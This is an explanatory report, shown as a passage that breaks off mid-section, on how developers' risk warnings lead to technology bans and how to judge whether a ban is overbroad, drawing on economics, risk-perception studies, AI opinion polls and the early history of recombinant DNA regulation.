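# Developer Risk Warnings and Overbroad Technology Bans

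## Warnings, bans and how to tell when a ban is overbroad

Developers and researchers sometimes warn that a new technology could do serious harm, and lawmakers sometimes respond by banning it. Such warnings have covered recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), nuclear power, genetically modified crops, cloning, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from Earth to cool it) and artificial intelligence, and lawmakers somewhere have banned, halted or tried to ban each one. Some of the resulting laws cover much more than the dangers anyone had identified.

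The warnings backfired only if they caused the bans and the bans were too broad. Both claims are harder to establish than they look. In several of these cases, the technology was banned even though its developers had offered reassurance, and a broad ban is sometimes the best available rule.

A developer here means a company, laboratory or researcher that builds the technology. A risk warning is a public statement by anyone that a technology could cause serious harm, so a campaigner's leaflet and a physicist's letter both count.

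### From a warning to a law

The path from a warning to a settled law usually has six steps. First, someone gives the warning. Second, an audience interprets it, perhaps more broadly than the speaker meant. For example, a newspaper reader may take a statement about one class of experiments as a statement about genetics as a whole. Third, a trigger event, such as an accident, a scandal or a disclosure, makes the matter urgent, though it may have little to do with the original warning. Fourth, the matter is taken up by a venue, meaning a body with the power to decide, such as a city council, a regulator, a legislature, a court or the voters in a referendum. Fifth, someone drafts a text, and its definitions determine what the law covers. Sixth, whoever is later in charge keeps the rule, revises it or lets it lapse.

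The order of the six steps varies, and a case can skip a step. A broad ban can come from any of them. For example, careless drafters may turn a precise warning into a broad ban. A specialist regulator may also write a narrow rule in response to a vague warning.

What comes out at the end also varies, and four kinds of outcome need separate names:

- A ban prohibits an activity as a class and leaves no room for case-by-case permission. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would do this to AI far more capable than people.
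- A moratorium is a ban with an ending built in, either a date or a condition. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed one on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1976.
- A de facto moratorium is a halt with no prohibiting law behind it, because the authorities stop issuing approvals. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the European Communities did this with biotech products between June 1999 and August 2003, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), in *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.
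- A targeted rule restricts only the uses, materials or conditions that carry a named hazard. An import rule that stops fruit from districts with a fruit-fly outbreak, and admits it from districts without one, is an example.

### Why a warning that came first may not be the cause

Suppose a group of scientists publishes a warning in March and a city council passes a ban in July. The warning may have caused the ban, or a single laboratory accident may have prompted both. Residents may also have opposed the laboratory for years, over noise or rents or distrust of the university, and cited the warning because it was the most respectable argument available. Or the scientists may have expected a law and published the warning to shape it, in which case the prospect of the ban caused the warning.

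Comparing cities is more useful than tracing the order of events for judging whether a warning led to a ban. If twenty cities read the same letter and only two pass bans, the letter alone cannot explain why those two acted, though it may have been necessary in both. Relevant evidence would include whether council members cited the letter, whether the draft bans borrowed its terms, and whether cities that had a similar accident but never saw the letter also passed bans. Cases chosen because they ended in a ban are a poor guide, since they leave out the warnings that nobody acted on.

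A warning can also greatly affect how broad a law is without being the reason the law exists. A council that already intends to act may ban everything if the warning is vague, or only one class of experiments if the warning names that class.

### A test of overbreadth

In this report, a rule is overbroad if it covers many activities that do not carry the hazard it is meant to prevent, and a workable narrower rule exists. Applying this definition requires counting the harmless activities the rule covers and judging whether regulators could have distinguished them from the harmful ones with the staff and tests they had at the time.

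Lawyers have used both ideas, though mostly separately. American free-speech law starts with how many of a statute's applications are unconstitutional. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the doctrine that a court will hold a whole statute invalid if it prohibits "a substantial amount of protected speech" relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep". A few unconstitutional applications are not enough.

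International trade law focuses on whether a less restrictive measure is feasible. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* governs rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. Under the agreement, a measure is too restrictive only if another measure is reasonably available, achieves the level of protection the country has chosen, and restricts trade significantly less.

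This legal test for breadth is hard to apply to a halt that nobody formally adopts. The WTO panel on European biotech approvals decided that the general moratorium was a procedural decision to delay, and that the Europeans had not applied it to reach their level of protection. It therefore fell outside the agreement's category of sanitary measures, as InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, explains in *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006).

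In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether it gets its content before or after people act, two questions that people tend to confuse. A legislature can narrow a ban in advance by listing the dangerous materials, or it can write a general standard, such as a duty of reasonable care, and let a court decide afterwards what that standard requires. Case-by-case review falls between the two, since the legislature sets the procedure and a reviewer decides what is allowed for each project.

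An example with invented numbers shows how the count and the feasibility of review interact. Suppose 5 of 100 projects are hazardous. Each project is worth 10, and each hazardous one causes harm of 400 if it goes ahead. With no rule, the total harm is 2,000. A ban prevents that harm but gives up all 100 projects, which are worth 1,000. So a ban is better than doing nothing, even though 95 of the 100 projects it stops are harmless.

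Now let a regulator review each project at a cost of 1. The reviewers wrongly block 10% of the safe projects and catch a share d of the hazardous ones. Reviewing costs 100. Wrongly blocking 9.5 safe projects (on average) costs 95. Catching hazardous projects gives up their value, which comes to 50d, and missing the rest costs 2,000(1 − d). Altogether:

cost of review = 100 + 95 + 50d + 2,000(1 − d) = 2,195 − 1,950d

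| Rule | Harm that still occurs | Value given up | Cost of reviewing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review, d = 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 100 | 440 |
| Review, d = 0.5 | 1,000 | 120 | 100 | 1,220 |

If reviewers catch nine hazardous projects in ten, review leads to less than half the total loss of a ban, so the ban is overbroad. The two are equally good when reviewers catch about 61% of hazardous projects (d ≈ 0.61), and the ban is the better rule if they catch only half. The ban stops the same 95 harmless projects however many hazardous ones reviewers would catch, so you can't tell from that number alone whether it is overbroad.

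The break-even point depends a good deal on the other numbers. If the harm from each hazardous project is ten times higher, at 4,000, the ban is better than review unless reviewers catch more than about 96% of hazardous projects. If harm stays at 400 but there is only 1 hazardous project instead of 5, the ban is worse than review at any value of d. It is even worse than having no rule, which would then result in harm of 400. People may therefore disagree about a ban because they differ on how common or severe the hazard is, even if they agree on how good the reviewers are.

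The arithmetic also depends on the assumptions that everyone obeys the ban, that policing it costs nothing, that harms add up one project at a time, and that d never improves. Economists have studied what happens without assumptions like these, and much of what they found favors bans, or at least hard limits, more than one might expect.

### When a hard limit beats a price

A government that wants less of something can cap it or tax it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman observed that economists in the Western tradition tend to prefer the tax, but argued that their theory gives them little reason to. If the government knows all the costs and benefits, the right tax and the right cap produce the same result, so any difference between them has to come from what the government does not know.

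Suppose a regulator wants a factory to clean its emissions but doesn't know what cleaning costs. If the regulator orders a fixed amount of cleaning, it gets that amount, whatever the expense. If it sets a price on pollution instead, the factory cleans until the next unit of cleaning costs as much as the price, so the amount depends on costs the regulator doesn't know. That uncertainty does little damage if each unit of cleaning is worth about as much as the last, but it does great damage near a threshold, such as Weitzman's example of the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

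He derives a formula for the advantage of the price over the quantity:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as output grows. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each unit adds less than the one before. The price is better when Δ is positive, and the fixed quantity is better when Δ is negative. With σ² = 2 and C″ = 1, B″ = −0.5 gives Δ = 0.5, so the price is better, while B″ = −3 gives Δ = −2, so the quantity is better. In general, the quantity is better if and only if benefits curve more than costs do.

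Uncertainty about benefits, which here include avoided harm, does not appear in the formula. To a close approximation, it makes a price and a quantity limit perform equally worse, unless benefits and costs move together. So not knowing how bad the harm might be, a common argument for hard limits on new technologies, is not by itself a reason to choose a limit over a price. A threshold past which things get much worse quickly does support a hard limit, and someone who wants a cap on these grounds should be able to say why they expect such a threshold.

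Weitzman does find an asymmetry that favors limits. As the benefit curve bends more sharply, or the marginal cost curve flattens, the loss from choosing a price grows without bound. The loss from choosing a quantity becomes as large only under a much rarer combination of conditions. He suspects that planners unsure of the curves will often choose the quantity because it avoids the worst mistakes.

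These results depend on strong assumptions. The government sends one simple instruction and can't change it for a while. Its uncertainty about marginal cost is small enough for a quadratic approximation to hold. The basic model also has only one producer. With many producers whose costs vary independently, the case for using a price is stronger, because a price shifts work to the producers who can do it cheaply.

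Weitzman's argument about quotas and standards applies only partly to bans. A ban is a quota of zero, but he assumes that the first unit of a good is worth more than it costs and that, beyond some point, further units are not, so the best amount is limited but above zero. His model can support a hard cap on a dangerous activity, but a ban requires a separate argument that even a little of the activity does more harm than good.

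### Why a simple prohibition is easier to enforce

Weitzman mentions in a footnote that a price may be at a disadvantage when an activity is hard to measure continuously but cheap to check on a pass-fail basis. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001) model costs of this sort in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*. They start from blue laws, which in some places forbid all liquor sales on Sundays. A special Sunday tax would be more refined, since people who badly wanted a bottle could pay extra for it. But a shopkeeper could record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the books to find out. Under a ban, an inspector can spot a violation by driving past the shop, and neighbors can phone in a report.

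In the model, an enforcer gains A from each conviction and pays c to prove a case in court. Violations of a prohibition cost nothing to find, but under a tax the enforcer also pays K to discover who has cheated. Suppose A is 10 and c is 4. If K is 3, pursuing a tax cheat costs 7, which is less than the gain, so the enforcer does it. Firms whose output is worth more than the damage keep operating, and the others leave. If K is 8, pursuing a cheat costs 12, so nobody does it and every firm pollutes untaxed. A prohibition would still work, because enforcing it costs only 4. If c were 11, neither rule would work, because proving a case would cost more than the enforcer gains from a conviction.

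Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the industry as a whole does more harm than good if every firm operates. Otherwise, shutting it down would be no better than leaving it alone. The 100 projects meet the same condition, since their total harm is 2,000 and their total value is 1,000. The prohibition in the model closes good firms along with bad ones, and the tax is better whenever enforcers can collect it. Glaeser and Shleifer also consider raising the enforcer's reward, but point out that larger rewards tempt enforcers to bring bad cases.

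They compare a ban with a tax, but critics of bans more often propose licensing or review. Much of the argument still applies to those alternatives. Neighbors can see that a laboratory is operating, but not whether it is keeping to the terms of its license. This is a second reason for d, the share of hazardous projects that reviewers catch, to be low. Reviewers may understand the science well and still have no way to check what happens after they grant approval.

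The argument is weaker for anything people can do out of sight. Passersby can see whether a liquor store is closed, but they can't see much of the research that goes on. If violations of the ban are also expensive to detect, the ban is still crude but no longer has its special advantage. Crude rules also invite workarounds. Glaeser and Shleifer note that when Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks continued to borrow through elaborate swap contracts with foreign firms.

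### Waiting when harm is irreversible

The 100-project example assumes that regulators never get better at spotting hazards. If they do get better, and the harm is permanent, there is a reason to hold off that doesn't depend on thresholds or enforcement. The argument goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974), which was about wild land. *Option Value* (Fisher and Michael Hanemann, 1989) restates the model more simply.

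A planner can develop a tract of land now, or preserve it and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent. The planner knows what development would bring today, but not what the developed or preserved land would be worth later. If the planner will learn nothing more before the second period, they can only compare averages. If they will learn these values by then, waiting lets them choose the better option in each case. The gain from keeping that choice open is the option value. It is never negative, because choosing the best option in each case is at least as good, on average, as choosing the option with the best average.

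The same reasoning applies to a technology. Suppose that launching it now brings a gain of 10 in the first period, and that nobody can withdraw it once it is launched. After the first period, it has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of doing harm of 200. The expected later value is 40, so launching now is worth 50. If nobody will learn anything in the meantime, waiting and then launching is worth 40, so it is better to launch at once. But if people will know which case holds by the second period, they can wait and launch only in the good case, which gives an expected value of 80. The option value is then 40, which exceeds the 10 lost to delay, so waiting is better even without risk aversion.

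Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the idea with partly real figures for a wild relative of corn that researchers found in a remote part of Mexico and hoped to breed into a perennial crop. In their example, developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.111 billion, against $0.763 billion for preserving it. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

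All of this depends on an assumption that Fisher and Hanemann call very important, that what people learn does not depend on whether they develop. The assumption fits the corn, since botanists study the plant by leaving its habitat alone. It may not fit a technology whose dangers show up only in use, as the economist Joshua Gans has argued about AI. In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, *Economic Policy*, the journal that commissioned his study, says that some harms, such as the replacement of workers, are hard to assess without real deployment, and that slowing down then makes little sense. Gans makes an important exception for deployment that nobody can undo, because knowledge that arrives too late to act on is worth much less. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* says more generally that delay has no benefit if it cannot resolve the ignorance.

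People presumably learn about most real technologies both by scaling them up and by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both ways and knows more than the regulator, but is too eager to scale because it underweights the harm to others or captures too much of the gain. They prove that an adjustable cap on how far the technology may scale in each period gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose on her own evidence and moves it as that evidence changes. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it does so because of what it has learned or expects to learn, and that caution benefits everyone else too. A cap held at zero until some piece of evidence arrives is a moratorium.

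The proof assumes that the firm also loses if the technology turns out to be harmful, so it does not cover a firm that would profit from a technology it knew to be dangerous. The regulator must also be able to observe the technology's scale and stop it from growing, which may be difficult.

An earlier paper by the same economists helps explain why the limit should be hard. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that becomes just confident enough after each stage without a disaster to continue, when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Under an ordinary tax on development, the resulting losses have no upper bound. A fixed quota, with free experimentation below it, prevents unbounded losses. They add that this policy need not hold up progress forever, and that the quota should change as the regulator learns.

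A limit that treats all sectors alike may also be too blunt. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that spreads across many sectors while society learns about its risks. In the model, gradual adoption is best, typically slow at first and faster later. Uniform regulation helps, but is generally not enough to achieve this.

The word "irreversible" also causes difficulty. Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that it is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in some sense permanent. If patients die because a moratorium delays a useful medicine, that loss is permanent too. The argument for waiting supports a ban only if the harm from going ahead is harder to undo than the harm from holding back, and someone has to show this for the technology in question.

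Even then, the argument supports a moratorium that produces information. A halt has no option value if nobody does the research during it, however permanent the harm would be. Under a roughly similar provision in the WTO agreement, a country may adopt a measure provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must seek the information it lacks and review the measure within a reasonable time.

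## How a warning changes what people fear and what they want banned

The calculation for judging a ban measures harm as the damage a project could do multiplied by the chance of that damage. Most people don't judge risk that way, and what they respond to instead helps explain why some warnings spread and others fade. But someone can fear a technology without wanting it banned, and most of the experiments below measured only fear.

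### What makes a technology seem risky

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, power mowers, handguns and nuclear power. As they explain in *Rating the Risks*, participants first ranked the 30 by risk, then gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The participants were three groups of lay people (students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a service club) and a group of experts.

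The students and the League members rated nuclear power the riskiest hazard. The club members put it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. The psychologists could find estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings matched these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean deaths per year. Lay ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

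Fear of catastrophe explained part of the gap. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American estimate, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with about a one-in-two-million chance of it happening in a given year.

Catastrophe mattered little for most of the other hazards, so the psychologists also asked for ratings of nine qualities, such as whether the risk is voluntary, how familiar it is and how much people dread it. They could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the deaths people expected in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' ratings. People rated nuclear power at or near the worst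 end of the scale on every quality, but saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar and less dreadful.

The nine qualities reduce to two factors, which Slovic later called dread risk and unknown risk. Dread has stronger support in this study because familiarity was not among the ratings used in the near-perfect prediction.

These findings all come from comparing hazards with one another, so they show which technologies people already feared, but not whether a warning would make anyone more afraid. They also don't show that the lay groups were wrong, because someone who gives extra weight to involuntary or catastrophic risks may care about more than the number of deaths.

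### How concern spreads

Slovic also co-wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which tries to explain why hazards that experts consider minor can cause a public uproar. It gives the example of a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or. Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of it because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%.

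They divide the process into two stages, the spread of information and society's response to it. In the first stage, a warning passes through "stations", such as the scientist who gives it, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station can strengthen or weaken it. Kasperson and colleagues list seven steps, which an invented case can illustrate:

1. A scientist says that one class of experiments might produce a dangerous microbe, and a reporter keeps the microbe but drops the class (filtering).
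2. A reader takes the article to be about the laboratory down the road (decoding).
3. The reader remembers an accident at some other laboratory and concludes that one is likely here (inference from a rule of thumb).
4. The reader decides that nobody should run such a risk near homes (attaching values).
5. Neighbors agree (checking with peers).
6. They resolve to oppose the laboratory (forming an intention).
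7. They go to a council meeting together (acting).

By the last step, the neighbors may be asking for something much broader than the scientist had in mind, though nobody has lied. In steps 1 and 2, people come to fear a wider range of things, and in step 4 they turn that fear into a demand.

Heavy coverage of a hazard can amplify concern even if it is accurate and balanced, because it keeps the hazard in people's minds and reminds them of earlier failures. Public disagreement among experts can add to the concern by suggesting that nobody understands the hazard. Dramatic reports and strong images, such as mushroom clouds, can also amplify it. Kasperson and colleagues doubt that reassurance can undo these effects, and cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

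In the second stage, the response to an event involving a new technology depends most on what people think the event means for the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory can cause much more alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control and that worse will follow. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to affect how people interpret an accident more than how they rate a hazard in a survey. Their response to the accident can also lead to stricter regulation and less acceptance of other technologies.

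The same process can also weaken a warning. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without seat belts as serious, well-documented risks that the public took fairly calmly.

That flexibility is also a weakness, because if a loud reaction counts as amplification and a quiet one as attenuation, the framework can describe any outcome afterward. Kasperson and colleagues call it "fledgling" and leave open whether a full theory could predict public responses. Other researchers have since tested parts of it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew as it was passed along.

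### When precautions cause concern

If people look for signs of danger, government precautions may frighten them. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested this in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, using the example of radiation from mobile phones and their base stations. Health authorities had found no convincing evidence that this radiation was harmful, but could not rule it out.

In their first experiment, 246 people read a text saying that, according to an international commission, existing exposure limits protect the public adequately. One group read nothing about precautions. The other three groups each also read about one precaution: the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible, local demands to keep base stations away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter for places where people spend long periods. Half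 the people in every group also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was enough. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt, from 1 to 7.

People who read that someone was taking or demanding precautions felt more threatened (F = 3.95, p = 0.009), though the difference was only marginally significant for the advice to minimize exposure. Wiedemann and Schütz give no standardized effect size, but their F value implies that the precaution texts accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The sentence about scientists' doubts had no detectable effect, and Wiedemann and Schütz suggest it may have been too weak.

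In the second experiment, with 84 participants, the precaution was to involve residents in choosing sites for base stations. This did not significantly change how threatened participants felt, but it lowered their trust that public health was protected (p = 0.021). Both samples were students and employees of the University of Innsbruck, mostly young, so the results needed repeating elsewhere.

The replications found a smaller and less consistent effect. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger experiment in nine countries. It found only partial support for the idea that precautions increase concern, and no support for the idea that they reassure people.

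In *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019) combined the experiments on precautions. Reading about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of base stations by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24). These effects are small. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who read about precautions has about a 55% chance of being more worried than a random person who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018), a dissertation by the same lead researcher, estimates the effect on the perceived risk of electromagnetic fields in general at 0.15, which was not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.34).

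It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the precautions themselves. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018) mentions a study in which people tended to worry more after reading any brochure about electromagnetic fields, even a purely technical one.

*Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered study of 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece. About half of them received six tips for reducing exposure to phone radiation, such as keeping calls short. The tips did not make people significantly more concerned, worried or afraid in either country, and did not reduce trust. The only measure that rose was how dangerous people in Germany thought phones were if nobody took precautions, which went from 3.21 to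 3.56 on a seven-point scale.

This does not quite contradict the earlier results. The German increase is about 0.23 standard deviations. The Greek increase, from 4.40 to 4.64, is about 0.15, which is close to the average of the earlier experiments but not statistically significant. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues also suggest that the tips had little effect because they concerned what people could do with their own phones. The 2005 texts mostly described rules and demands for rules. If that explains the difference, a law may be more alarming than advice, and a ban could add to the fear that led to it, though none of the studies tested a ban.

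Researchers have also tried to write precautionary messages that don't cause concern. For *Improving precautionary communication in the EMF field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) surveyed 1,717 Australians. According to Böhmert, explaining why the authorities were giving the advice made no difference, but explaining why the precautions work made people think that using a phone without them was more dangerous.

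There is little evidence on how concern about a risk affects the policies people support. Böhmert found that precautionary advice did not make people more anxious, and concluded that the rise in perceived risk was too small to have further effects. But in an experiment by Cousin and Siegrist that Böhmert reviews, 54% of people who had read precautionary advice tended to change how they used their phones over the next two weeks, compared with 35% of those who had not. In another, by Nielsen and colleagues, people who had read how to reduce their exposure were less willing to accept a base station near their homes than people who had read only brief facts. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring a policy preference, but opposing a nearby base station is a much weaker position than wanting to ban mobile phones.

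In 2010, 81% of Greeks were concerned about electromagnetic fields, against 24% of Germans, according to Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues. Yet Böhmert reports that by 2018 no country had banned mobile phones. A few had set stricter limits, and health authorities in 20 of 35 countries surveyed gave precautionary advice. Governments responded to widespread concern about an unproven hazard with targeted rules or advice, presumably in part because people already relied on their phones.

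### Who gives the warning

People judge a message partly by its source. Kasperson and colleagues write that people are likely to find an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates credible, and to be skeptical of a press release from the nuclear industry. In their example of a statement against the speaker's interest, a regulator or a company official resigns "in conscience", and people may conclude that the managers are hiding the risks. Giving up a job suggests that the official believes there is a problem.

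An example with invented numbers shows why motive matters so much. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous. She believes its developer would warn the public half the time if it were dangerous, but only 5% of the time if it were safe, because a false alarm would drive customers away. If the developer does issue a warning, she should now think the chance of danger is about 71%:

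(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71

Now suppose she suspects that warnings help the developer, by making the product sound powerful or by prompting rules that smaller competitors can't afford. If she thinks the developer would issue a warning 40% of the time even if the technology were safe, the same warning raises her estimate only from 20% to about 24%. Similarly, she learns nothing from a developer's reassurance if it would call its product safe whether or not it was.

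A listener who suspects a developer's motive should therefore find its warning less convincing, but she may be no less eager for regulation. She has also learned that she can't rely on the developer to tell her about danger, which gives her a reason to want someone else to check.

Recent American polls on AI fit this account. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even so, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards. Gallup (2026) reports that only 27% of Americans trust businesses even somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. These polls can't establish whether distrust of the companies leads people to fear the technology or the reverse.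 Prior beliefs also affect trust in the message. The 2019 review by Boehmert and colleagues found that people's existing views of the risk from phone radiation influence how credible they find information about it.

### What AI warnings have changed

Hoes and Gilardi found experimentally that existential-risk narratives about AI made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms, according to the research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). They were testing some critics' claim that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harm it is already doing.

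This is good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. The review points out that the evidence doesn't show whether such narratives divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A legislature has limited time, so a bill on extinction could still crowd out one on hiring algorithms even if voters care about both.

The finding is about concern, and neither it nor any of the phone experiments compares support for a ban with support for a targeted rule, so they don't show which of the two a warning makes more popular. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive a warning from an AI company, the same warning from an independent scientist, or no warning, and then asking everyone about both a ban and a safety-testing requirement.

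Polls from 2026 show little sign of a sudden rise in general concern. In February, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October, after leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, 64% told another pollster that it was developing too fast. The pollsters offered slightly different answer choices, so the figures are only roughly comparable. In a Quinnipiac poll taken after what the pollster calls recent warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

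Anger seems to have grown more. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The polls don't show whether warnings, job losses or something else caused this.

### Regulate, pause or ban

We can't learn which law people want by asking general questions about danger. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But people who want a ban and people who only want more safety research can both agree with the statement.

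Pollsters who do name a policy get very different results depending on how they ask. Two of the polls in the table come from groups that campaign on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed adults about advanced AI, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of likely voters.

| Pollster | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% |
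| AI Policy Institute | No building of AI smarter than people until its developer has demonstrated control over it | 82% |
| Future of Life Institute | Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters |
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause on development until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Rutgers University | Strict regulation because of the risks (25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation) | 59% |
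| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% |

Three of these proposals are moratoria, meaning they would stop some kind of AI development until a safety condition is met. Support for them ranges from 30% to 82%. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed with a statement about smarter-than-human AI, and they could agree without giving up anything they use now. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and made people choose between stopping and other options, and 47% preferred to slow down. The polls also differ in date and sample, but offering a milder option probably explains much of the gap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on September 18, 2026, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

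The table includes no permanent ban, so it doesn't show how many people would support one. Support for moratoria also overlaps with support for targeted rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of respondents wanted to stop development and 86% wanted independent standards. At most 14% did not support the standards, so at least 16% supported both. More than half of the people who would stop development would therefore also accept a rule that lets it continue under outside supervision.

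## How scientists' warnings about recombinant DNA reached city councils

The history of recombinant DNA shows how a warning can lead to a law, whereas the phone experiments and AI polls measure only fear or opinion. In the early 1970s, some of the scientists developing the technique publicly warned about it and named the experiments that worried them. Two years later, a city council was debating whether Harvard University could do such work.

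### A warning about particular experiments

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumor virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, objected at once because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he feared that an escaped strain could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg at first saw no real danger, but that Mertz gave up the experiment. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal DNA inside bacteria, and more biologists began to worry.

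In July 1974, Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*, now known as the Berg letter. They asked colleagues to put off the experiments they thought most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The pause was to last until scientists could judge the hazards better or stop the organisms from spreading. They also called for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research. They acknowledged that the risks were potential, since few experiments had tested for actual ones. The pause was voluntary, and other recombinant DNA work could go on.

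The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, counts 155 participants, most of them molecular biologists, along with 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist. After three days they agreed to replace the pause with safety guidelines.

The guidelines would rank experiments by estimated hazard and require stronger containment for the riskier ones. Physical containment had four levels. P1 required little more than ordinary laboratory practice, and P2 was somewhat stricter. *Current Opinion* (1976), by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who opposed the research, describes the upper two levels. A P3 laboratory had controlled entry and low air pressure, so that air flowed inward. A P4 laboratory added air locks, showers, changes of clothing, and treatment of waste and air. Biological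 containment was an additional safeguard that used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, such as a grade of weakened *E. coli* called EK2.

The effects of the two barriers multiply. As an invented example, suppose that a 10-liter culture contains 10 trillion bacteria, that one in a million escapes, and that one in 100 million of those can survive outside. The average number of survivors is then:

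10¹³ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.1

That is one surviving bacterium for every ten cultures. If all the escaped bacteria could survive, each culture would produce 10 million survivors. The number also grows with volume, so a 10,000-liter factory tank with the same two barriers would produce about 100 survivors per batch.

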